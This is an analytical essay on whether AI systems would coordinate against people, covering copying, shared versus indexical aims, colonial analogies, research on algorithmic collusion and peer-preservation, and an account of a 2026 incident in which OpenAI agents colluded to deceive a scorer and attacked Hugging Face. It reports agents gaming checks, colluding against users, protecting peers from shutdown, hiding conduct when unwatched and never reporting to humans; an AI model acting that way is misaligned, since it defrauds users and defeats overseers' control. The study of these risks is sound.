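Hanson and Kokotajlo both expect AIs to compete with one another. Hanson expects this competition to restrain them, while Kokotajlo thinks they could shut people out and still compete. Other people doubt that the rivalry would be very strong, since many AI systems will be copies of one another. Still others expect even copies to diverge once they work for different owners.

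### What copying does

Every instance of a model starts with the same aims from training, including any that nobody intended. An empire, by contrast, had to recruit its soldiers and clerks individually, and often learned only later what those recruits wanted.

Copies of a model can also stay alike, because a developer can send the same update to every running copy, and what one copy learns can be sent to the others as a file. Cortés's veterans could tell a new recruit about the Aztecs, but they could not give him their memories. For these reasons, some people think a million instances of a model would be closer to a single agent than any nation has been.

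However, the developer controls those updates until AI systems take over their own training, so the updates do not help the systems unite against people. Copying also spreads a system's aims equally well whether they are good or bad.

Suppose each newly trained model has a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, an invented figure. If the world runs a million copies of one model, there is a 0.2 chance that all of them are misaligned, and otherwise none are. If it runs ten models whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 0.89, but the chance that all ten are falls to about one in ten million. Running a variety of models therefore makes it much less likely that the world has no trustworthy AI, though more likely that some AI is misaligned. The faults of real models would not be independent, because developers use similar methods, so the true chances would lie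 between those of the one-model and ten-model cases.

Copies of an AI may also develop different values. In his 2025 conversation with Patel, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil complained that people imagine one AI whose goals never change, and ignore poor coordination between AIs and shifts in their values. An instance that spends a year keeping notes for a hospital may end up with different priorities from one that spends the year at a bank. How much they diverge depends on how much each remembers, which developers can limit.

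### Identical aims and shared aims

Even perfect copies can be on opposite sides if their goals are indexical, meaning that each copy's goal refers to itself, as when a climber wants to reach the summit himself. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* contrasts an AI that wants to own as many paperclips as possible with one that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Two copies of the first AI would compete, while two copies of the second would be partners because neither minds which of them makes the paperclips.

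The same holds when each copy's goal is for its own user to win. Suppose a man will sell his van for anything above $6,000, and a woman will pay up to $10,000 for it. Each asks an AI agent to negotiate, and both agents are copies of the same model.

If two copies of an AI negotiate a sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller, and each wants the best result for "my user", they are opponents. Every $100 added to the price helps the seller and hurts the buyer, so each copy hides its user's limit. They might settle on $8,000, or bluff so hard that they lose the sale. If the seller's copy suggested a trick at the buyer's expense, the buyer's copy would refuse and have good reason to warn the buyer.

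Now suppose both copies want as much money as possible to go into an account that pays for computers to run their model. This aim is about the state of the world and is the same whichever copy has it. The copies immediately tell each other their users' limits. The buyer's copy tells its user that $9,900 was the lowest price it could get, the seller's copy tells its user that $6,100 was the highest, and the $3,800 difference goes into the account as "fees".

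| What each copy wants | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best result for "my user" | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Money in the model's account | $9,900 | $6,100 | $100 | $100 | $3,800 |

Both users gain a little, so neither has an obvious reason to complain. The copies are colluding, and their shared aim is enough for that without any loyalty to each other. An aim about the world could also be harmless. If both copies wanted to maximize the two users' combined gain, they would be just as frank with each other and never lose a worthwhile sale by bluffing.

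Aims that refer to "my user" protect the two users from each other's agents, but they do not protect anyone else. Both copies might record a false price to cheat the tax office. Similarly, each conquistador wanted gold for himself, so their aims were identical but not shared. They fought one another over the proceeds, but this did not protect the people whose gold they took.

Whether copies of an AI system share an aim or each have their own matters less for takeover than it might seem. Suppose each copy wants only to keep itself running. The copies compete for computers, but all of them would be safer if people could no longer switch any of them off. This gives them a common interest against people, though any copy might betray the rest in return for a guarantee of its own survival. That guarantee would tempt copies with a shared aim only if it served the aim.

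Developers might try to use divisions between AI systems. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* suggests paying AI inspectors from a fixed total, in proportion to the flaws each one finds. If two inspectors agree to report only one flaw each, they each get half the reward, the same as if they had each reported five. They gain nothing from the agreement, and either could get five-sixths of the reward by reporting five flaws while the other reports one. But this only works on systems that want the reward for themselves. Two inspectors that both want a particular flaw to survive can leave it unreported regardless of the payment, and it is unclear how easily a developer could ensure that its systems are selfish in this way.

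### Systems that resemble one another

Different models do not share weights, but they may still have a lot in common. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI systems might have many of the same goals, and might find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. He does not claim to know, but he considers each at least reasonably likely if developers make the systems by very similar processes, since they would then be more like one another than like humans in many ways.

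One objection is that today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they may resemble people more than this argument assumes. Another is that resemblance is a poor guide to alliances. Cortés and Narváez fought each other, though they were much more alike than either was like Moctezuma. Systems that pursue their goals without limit might also come into conflict over tiny differences. An AI that maximizes small paperclips and one that maximizes big paperclips would seem almost the same to a person, but they would compete for the same steel.

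They could still divide the steel to avoid a damaging war, and neither has any reason to set some aside for hospitals. Similarity probably helps most with this kind of bargain, because systems that reason alike can better predict whether the other will keep its word. Similarity makes cooperation easier but doesn't give the systems a reason to cooperate, so Karnofsky's point is stronger for systems that are already misaligned.

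### Kokotajlo's ten minds

The number of separate parties also matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo expects one to five companies, each running about a million copies of one to three of its smartest models. That gives one to fifteen models, which he rounds to about ten minds. If they are superintelligent, he says, their values will determine what robot armies do and what people read on their phones.

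He reaches this number by assuming huge returns to scale, meaning that an enormous training run in an enormous data center gives much better results than many small ones. He also assumes that governments won't agree to spread AI development out. He thinks that with early regulation, progress might instead happen across millions or even billions of small clusters of chips with different owners, but he doesn't expect this by default.

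*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes a more scattered situation, in which multiple actors in many countries develop and deploy AI, and it spreads unevenly across industries. This contradicts Kokotajlo less than it appears to, because thousands of firms in a hundred countries can deploy AI while most of them rent it from the same few suppliers.

The weaker step is inferring the number of minds from the number of models. A million copies of a model make up one mind only if they share aims. If each copy aims to help its own user win, ten models with a million copies each could amount to ten million parties. Kokotajlo hopes for a future somewhat like this, in which every person has an AI representative that looks after that person in particular, and the representatives negotiate so that nobody loses too badly. The representatives could all run on one model and still be divided, because the people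 they serve are divided.

Even if there were exactly ten minds, they would not be one actor. Fourteen governments sent delegates to the Berlin Conference in 1884, but Europe was not united. Small numbers do make deals easier. Ten parties form 45 pairs, each of which might quarrel or cheat, while a thousand parties form almost half a million. The powers at Berlin were few enough to negotiate together, while the peoples of Africa were too numerous to do the same. If AI ends up concentrated in a few models and people remain divided into about two hundred countries, the AI side would start with the same advantage.

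### "Why don't the young people coordinate?"

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, told Patel that they expect AI to eventually do most of the economy's work. Erdil agreed that if the AIs somehow all decided to take over, they could probably do it. But he was not sure that "all AIs" is a natural class, a group whose members share something deeper than a name. He said that young people could also cause a great deal of trouble if they acted together, but they don't.

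Young people are a good comparison for AI systems. They have some interests in common, such as paying less tax to fund other people's pensions. But most of them have closer ties to their families, employers and countries than to other people their age, so they are on both sides of nearly every dispute. AI systems with different owners would also be on both sides of most disputes.

Patel conceded that people misuse this kind of argument, citing Marxists who wonder why a class does not rise up. He answered that AIs are different because many are copies of each other. They would also have lower transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the partner keeps to them. Two AIs might agree in seconds on a contract that would take two companies' lawyers a month. He also repeated Kokotajlo's point that Cortés won even though the Spaniards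 were divided.

The two parts of Patel's answer support different conclusions. Copying could give AIs a shared aim, but low transaction costs only make it easier to pursue whatever aims they have. Easier contracting would help the van's buyer and seller as much as a conspiracy. Low transaction costs favor the AI side only if AIs find it easier to deal with each other than with people.

Besiroglu doubts that this gap would last. He thinks people mistakenly imagine very capable AIs alongside a human society that has not adapted to them. If people lose money because they communicate and coordinate poorly with AIs, they have an enormous incentive to improve. Many would presumably rely on AI assistants, which would narrow the gap only if the assistants were loyal. A Māori chief in 1840 could also hire a translator, but the treaty shows that the choice of translator mattered a great deal.

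Erdil gave another reason not to be alarmed, similar to Hanson's argument about law. Once AIs already receive nearly all the income, they would gain little by breaking the economy's rules to take the rest. But a million copies with one shared aim would need those rules less. The argument also assumes that a small gain isn't worth taking, and Patel pointed out that the East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals instead of taking over.

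When Patel pressed him, Erdil accepted that AIs might unite against people, but he called this a weaker claim than saying that they would. He thought the best evidence against their uniting was that existing systems behaved well. That is harder to say after the incidents of 2026.

### Coordination by degrees

Matthew Barnett, who raised the smallpox objection to Kokotajlo's essay, also argues against the view that advanced AIs will coordinate so well that they merge into a single agent. He agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he thinks this ability will improve gradually, vary between systems, and not come automatically with intelligence. In his view, people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating and still far from perfect.

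If so, nobody has to solve the problem of a flawless AI coalition while humans are in charge, because no such coalition will exist yet. People would also see AI systems gradually acting more as a bloc, notice harms while they were still small, and be able to pull back.

Critics reply that gradual progress can still end in a single agent, and that conquest never required perfect coordination. Colonial history supports the second point. The East India Company conquered Bengal even though its head office learned of its wars half a year late. A colonizer's coordination matters relative to that of its opponents, who in India were also divided.

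A gradual rise in ability can also cause a sharp rise in danger. Suppose ten AI systems plot together, and the plot fails if any of them informs. If each independently keeps quiet with probability 0.8, all ten do so with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If the systems become more reliable, so that each keeps quiet with probability 0.9, the figure rises to 0.35, and at 0.95 it reaches 0.60. With only two plotters, it is already 0.64 when each keeps quiet with probability 0.8, so it also matters whether there will be few minds or many.

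Barnett could fairly answer that people would watch the trend and stop before it reached 0.95, but that depends on whether they can measure it. People can easily see AI systems running a supply chain together, but coordination that consists of not reporting something is hard to see. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a united AI side will appear overnight, but little reason to expect that people will notice it in time.

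### Many services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether advanced AI has to consist of agents at all. He objects that studies of very capable AI usually picture a mind that pursues goals rationally, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He prefers to focus on what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. One service might translate documents, another might design proteins, and a third might help develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, though no part would need to have goals for the whole collection. People could still build agents, but as one product among many.

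If AI develops this way, asking whether "the AIs" will unite is a bit like asking whether the world's electricity, water and postal services will. One objection is that the division into services won't hold, because either the separate services lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, or one of them has enough of it to be a dangerous agent itself. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion does not depend on limiting the systems' intelligence. He thinks people can prevent even superintelligent systems from colluding by giving them different knowledge and roles, making some compete to propose solutions and others compete to find faults, and keeping them all from remembering earlier rounds.

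Drexler's picture of separate systems has held up less well. He imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but has since acknowledged that a single language model can provide many of them. A translator and a critic, for example, may both be instances of one model with different instructions. He also now thinks people will probably build general agents, though he sees little need for them. A customer who wants to make money would rather tell one system to earn it than manage fifty services himself.

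Different tasks can still divide copies of one model if the instructions shape each copy's aims. But if the copies also share an unintended aim from training, their division into services may be superficial.

Karnofsky therefore wants developers to divide AI systems on purpose. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he proposes using AI systems to audit one another. This could fail if the auditors also had unintended aims and did best by not reporting the worst problems. To reduce that risk, developers could make the systems different enough that they struggle to coordinate.

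In one of Karnofsky's examples, an AI with its own plans might find a security flaw in software and save it for later. But suppose a developer trains several systems only to find and fix flaws, and rewards each for catching what the others missed. Each then has a strong reason to report a flaw at once, and if the systems are varied enough, none can be confident that the others will keep quiet about it. Karnofsky doesn't expect this to work forever, because AI systems might eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. He thinks a race between developers is the most likely way to reach that point too soon.

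### AI systems and colonizers compared

The table compares two kinds of AI group with the main colonial parties. The entries for colonizers are generalizations, and those for AI apply to systems that still run on computers people control.

| | Communication | Common origin | Loyalty to a principal | Ability to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home governments** | Days at home, months to a colony | Strong within a state, weak between rival states | Ministers answered to a monarch or parliament | Could abandon their own colonists, but seldom did for long |
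| **Conquistadors** | Days within an expedition, months to Spain | One king and one religion | Weak towards governors, stronger towards the king | Easy between Spanish captains, ruinous if they joined a native ruler |
| **Company servants in India** | About half a year between London and Bengal | Mostly British | Limited, since many put private trade first | Possible, but Indian rulers could not offer a safe retirement in Britain |
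| **Settlers** | Days to neighbors, months to the metropole | Varied by colony | Weak where land was at stake | Often defied their government, rarely joined native peoples |
| **Missionaries** | Months to their societies | Shared faith, rival churches | Split between church, Crown and converts | Could speak up for native people and remain in colonial society |
| **Copies of one model** | Seconds, if their operators connect them | The same weights | Each copy may serve a different user | Easy if aims refer to "my user", pointless if the copies share an aim |
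| **Models from different developers** | Seconds, if their operators connect them | Similar data and methods | Different companies and users | Plausible, since no model owes the others anything |

AI systems look more unified than any empire on the first two points. A message that once took half a year to reach Bengal now takes about a second. Two copies of a model are also more alike when they start work than any two Spanish colonizers were.

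However, people control the channels AI systems use to communicate, whereas ministers in London could not stop settlers from talking to their neighbors. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* suggests giving AI systems fewer ways to communicate and shutting them down after each interaction. The people who run AI systems therefore have some control over whether those systems communicate faster than colonizers did or hardly at all, although a system may use an unguarded channel without permission.

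AIs look less unified in their loyalties. The conquistadors' king gave them a reason not to desert to native rulers, but AI systems have no comparable authority of their own. The developers and governments that can reward them, pardon them or give them legal rights are on the human side. An AI that informs on other AIs does not give up a home, a family or a pension. In this respect it is more like a missionary, who could take a native people's side against the settlers and stay on good terms with the governor.

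If many copies of an AI shared an aim about the world, they would be more united than any army Cortés or Clive commanded. Every colonial party contained people who wanted something for themselves, which is why Gasca could break up Gonzalo Pizarro's army with pardons and promises. Copies with a shared aim would not want anything for themselves, so there might be no offer that would turn one against the rest. This would be true even if only one developer's model were misaligned in this way.

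Customers' choices may strongly affect how large such a group could become. If one model is clearly the best, companies and governments will want it for most jobs, including checking on other AIs, so its copies will end up checking each other's work. A government could require the checker to come from a different developer, but it would often have to accept a weaker one, and a government in a race might not think the added independence was worth that.

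## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems acting together

If a company has copies of one model check each other's work, it needs to know whether the copies would report one another. Researchers have begun to study such questions, mostly in small experiments. The largest piece of evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on another company.

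*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the ways groups of AI systems can go wrong into three classes. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although they would all do better if they did. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people need them not to. In a simulated example of miscoordination, one AI driver has learned American driving customs and another Indian ones. Both try to let an ambulance through, but they pull over to different sides and block it.

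Only the third class, collusion, involves AI systems uniting against people, though the other two can also hurt people. Hammond and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include sellers' AI agents that keep prices high together. Those agents serve their owners well and harm only the customers, unlike agents that conspire against the people they work for.

### Is one model consistent?

If a single model does not pursue the same thing from one attempt to the next, its copies are unlikely to pursue the same thing either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of consistency by splitting a model's errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors,

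error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model's error is its bias² plus its variance. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time is right on average, so its error of 16 is all variance. A third model answers 11 or 15 equally often, so its average is 13, its bias is 3, its variance is 4 and its error is 9 + 4 = 13. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and about 0.31 for the third.

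In this scheme, a model's errors count as bias when it consistently pursues the wrong goal and as variance when it fails differently each time. Failures of the second kind look more like industrial accidents than a plot.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

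Hard questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts were much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* still argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is right.

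The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The study also included small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

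RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure is a poor guide to danger because it captures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, however small the total error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would almost always do exactly what it set out to do. He also notes that Gemma 3, another family of models, became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions.

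One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also revised its blog post about the paper. Another author, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the main conclusion. He replied that if variance dominates, a goal the model was not trained to pursue is less likely to be the same across instances or over time. He made an exception for bad goals that training itself rewards.

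This reply bears directly on whether copies would form a unified actor, because copies of a model share its bias and differ only in their random errors. Even a small bias can matter a great deal across many copies. Suppose a system should ideally leave some outcome alone, but each copy nudges it up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. The bias is 0.02, so bias² is 0.0004 and variance is 0.9996. By the study's measure, more than 99.9 percent of the error is incoherent. But if a million copies act independently, the upward nudges will outnumber the downward ones by about 20,000, give or take 1,000, so the population would push the outcome steadily upward even though any single copy's behavior would look like noise.

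Averaging o4-mini's answers had a similar effect in the study. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for votes or purchases, whose effects add up, but less well for a long plan, where one copy's blunder can ruin what the others have done. The authors note that actions in the world often cannot be reversed. Inconsistent copies would therefore be bad at conspiring unless they could check one another's work.

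### Games, prices and bargains

Sellers can keep prices high without sharing an aim or communicating. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price and 5 a week when both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns 15 in the first week, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 a week from then on. Because the one-time gain of 5 is followed by a loss of 5 every week, each seller can decide to keep its price high out of self-interest alone.

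In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market of this kind. Each agent saw past prices and was told to maximize its own long-run profit. The agents were not told to cooperate and could not message each other, but prices still settled well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war.

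The agents coordinated with no one in command, and doing so required very little unity. Each would have undercut the other if that had been more profitable. The cartel existed only because the game lasted many rounds and each agent could see the other's prices.

Copies of one model do not always cooperate, even when it would benefit them all. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes placed 12 copies of a model in a game in which any gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The most successful half survived each generation, and newcomers learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with far higher scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Every group consisted of identical copies, so being copies cannot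 by itself explain why some groups cooperated and others did not.

Telling a model that it is playing with a copy of itself does not always make it more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) had models decide how much to contribute to a common pot. They told some models that the other player was another AI and others that it was the same model. This changed how much the models contributed, but whether they gave more or less depended on the rest of the instructions. The result fits poorly with the theory that copies will cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way. Models that recognize a copy may need some further reason to trust it.

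Groups that mix models have other problems. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play each other in simple two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest, and it punished a single betrayal for the rest of the game. It did badly when the players had to take turns getting their preferred result. This failure is closer to miscoordination than to conflict, because both players would have gained from taking turns. GPT-4 played better when the researchers first asked it to predict the other player's move.

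In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers bargain over consumer goods on behalf of users. Results depended heavily on which model each side used, and users with weaker agents tended to get worse deals. Some buyers' agents spent more than their users could afford. This looks like ordinary rivalry and incompetence, and nothing suggests the agents were secretly cooperating.

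The models in these games are much less capable than the best systems of 2026, and the stakes were points or imaginary money. The experiments also gave each agent its aim in the instructions, so they can show how agents behave when their aims differ, but not whether copies of a model share an aim that nobody gave them.

### Tests of loyalty to other AIs

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would protect another AI system from shutdown. They gave eight models, from three American and three Chinese developers, tasks that would lead to the other system's shutdown if done properly. All eight sometimes protected it by deliberately introducing errors into their work, changing settings to disable a shutdown, pretending to comply, or copying its weights elsewhere.

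In one version a model had to grade other AI agents. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching, but altered the scores or saved the other model's weights when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone. The models learned about the other system from documents they came across while working.

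This is worrying for Karnofsky's plan to have AI systems audit each other, but the reason for the behavior matters. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) mentions two possible reasons. Models may have picked up human ideas about loyalty and survival from their training text. Or they may apply their safety training, which teaches them to avoid harm, too broadly and treat deleting a working AI as a harm.

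A model with the first motive might side with AI systems against people in many situations. A model with the second should be just as reluctant to delete a hospital's only copy of its records or to give a human worker a grade that would get her fired. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by repeating the test with the records or the worker in place of the AI. In either case, a model that protects a peer from a user's order has put that peer ahead of one instruction, and putting AI systems ahead of humanity would go much further.

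Models show a milder kind of favoritism when they judge writing. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues asked models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. They report that the models chose the AI-described item more often than human judges did. The human judges serve as a control for quality. If AI systems write better descriptions, people should prefer them too, and to some extent they did. The remaining gap might be a preference for AI writing as such, but it could also mean that models and people have different tastes.

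In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng ran a stronger test of the link between recognition and preference by training models to become better or worse at identifying their own summaries. Models that were better at this tended to rate their own summaries further above those of others. This is evidence that models favor their own work in particular, which would divide different models as judges rather than unite them. It would also make copies of one model lenient judges of each other's work.

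### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The people who made the tasks estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone in. From July 7, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks at once, and many of the agents ran for days.

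On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software system it shared with other agents. Others found it, and 53 of them posted more than a thousand messages within three hours. OpenAI later invited two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in the shared system by July 13. About 95 percent of the agents were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

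The agents were trying to get a program called the scorer to mark their tasks as passed. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed likely to have information about how the scorer worked. On July 11, after one agent found a way into the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in.

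In fact, OpenAI's scorer never read those records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. Pooling their discoveries on the board had let the agents correct many individual mistakes, but it left this bias in place because nearly all of them shared it.

No agent commanded the rest. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and this second agent became the main organizer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a fifth of all work assignments on July 9, but only about a twentieth by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the second agent.

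Other agents organized the attack on Hugging Face, and the main organizer soon stopped pursuing it. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on July 12. Activity then fell sharply, but a large share of the ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the others could have continued without leaders.

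The agents made rules for working together, including vetoes and calls to hold off. Sometimes these worked. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. But another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents also overwrote each other's files, and one accidentally impersonated another. After that, at least 19 agents began cryptographically signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent an order. Hammond and colleagues would call much of this miscoordination, and it happened during otherwise successful collusion.

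About 500 of the agents that used the board did not take part in the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Investigators looked at 533 agents that were active at the time and had already been on the board for some hours. More than 90 percent quickly joined, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. Most of the other non-participants had probably stopped running before the attack began or arrived after it was largely over. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board were not invited, so they cannot be counted as refusing.

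The investigators found one agent that called the activity malicious and kept away. Another continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many more noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One of them wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the roughly 1,200 agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. If the agents had decided independently, the absence of reports would suggest that fewer than 1 in 400 was inclined to report, because at a rate of 1 in 400 the chance of no reports would be only about 5% ((1 − 1/400)^1,200 ≈ 0.05). But nearly all were copies of one model in much the same situation, so the result may be closer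 to one decision repeated 1,200 times.

Davidson hopes that one AI faction would inform on the rest. In this incident, any single agent could have exposed the others, but none did. However, nobody had offered the agents anything for informing or given them an obvious person to tell. The incident is therefore a poor test of Davidson's proposal, though it is a fair test of what happens without such an offer.

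The agents began with separate aims, because each had to pass its own task, but they had a common interest in the scorer, since a way to cheat it would help them all. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. Only 25 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

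A common interest explains why the agents traded information, but not why some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances and could only help others. One recruit got permission for such an experiment on condition that it accept "permadeath". Another agent tried to postpone its sacrifice, but went through with it after a third pressed it to keep its promise. An agent that cared only about passing its own task would have refused to take part in these experiments.

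Agents that made sacrifices often had little to lose, though. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, or had little of their budget left. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version just before submitting its work, because the risk to its score seemed too great. Agents also made explicit trades, each promising to help the other in the same way. They seem to have pursued an aim of their own while having some concern for the group, but no one has measured how much weight each had.

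Training may account for some of that concern. OpenAI says it meant most agents to work alone, but that in a fraction of cases it let models hand work to other agents and communicate with them. One of its researchers told the investigators that this training might explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents had begun leaving files of notes for one another before the attack, during training in May, when researchers gave them tasks that should have been impossible. If the notes helped agents get better scores, training would have rewarded their use. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* (2026).

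The agents shared the narrow aim of beating a test, and the investigators found little reasoning about how to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. The investigation did not examine whether the same agents would have joined in something much worse. Still, the case shows that hundreds of AI agents can organize a serious crime within three days without a common plan at the start, a single commander or permission to communicate.

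The investigation also became a small test of AI systems as auditors. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. They noticed no outright lies in the model's reports but were not confident that they would have detected any. Careless reading could explain these failures as well as loyalty could, and a model from another developer might have read just as carelessly.

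### Systems from rival developers

Every agent on the board was an OpenAI model working on the same kind of task, so the incident is good evidence about copies, weaker evidence about two models from one developer, and no evidence about alliances between rival developers' systems. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, but each group did so separately.

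The clearest example of cooperation between different models comes from a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. In the simulation, different models operate competing vending machines and can email one another. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to agree on prices. The model also cheated them, as members of human cartels often do, by sending them to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself, and by charging a rival heavily when that rival ran short of stock. The instructions had told each model to do whatever it took to make money, and Opus 4.6 seems to have realized that it was in a game.

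Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, hosted agents running on models from several developers. Some posts that called for private languages or complained about human owners drew a lot of attention. But people could write posts themselves or tell their agents what to write, and Wiz, a security firm, found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. This makes it hard to tell from Moltbook what AI systems would do by themselves.

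Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A government that uses a second developer's model to check the first therefore gets less independence than it might expect. Both models may miss the same problem without colluding, just as the agents on the board were all mistaken about the scorer.

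The table sets out the main findings. None of them concerns single command over all AI systems, for which there is no evidence.

| Finding | Sense of unity | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues: errors become less consistent as models reason longer | Shared aims, which require some consistency between copies | Whether copies have a small bias in common that adds up across a large population |
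| Fish and colleagues: two GPT-4 agents keep prices high without messages | Coordination without command | Whether agents would act against their own users |
| Vallinder and Hughes: some groups of copies cooperate far better than others | Coordination without command | How newer models behave when the stakes are real |
| Potter and colleagues: eight models protect another AI from shutdown | Possibly shared aims | Whether the motive is loyalty to AI systems or a general reluctance to do harm |
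| Laurito and colleagues: models prefer items that an AI has described | None directly; a common taste could favor AI systems without coordination | Whether models would favor AI systems when people's interests are at stake |
| Wijk and colleagues: about 700 agents join an attack | Coordination under several leaders, a common interest in deceiving the scorer, and some shared aims | Whether rival developers' systems would combine, or whether agents would inform if people made them an offer |
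| Andon Labs: competing models agree on prices and cheat each other | Coordination without command, and a common interest against customers | Whether such an agreement would last outside a game |
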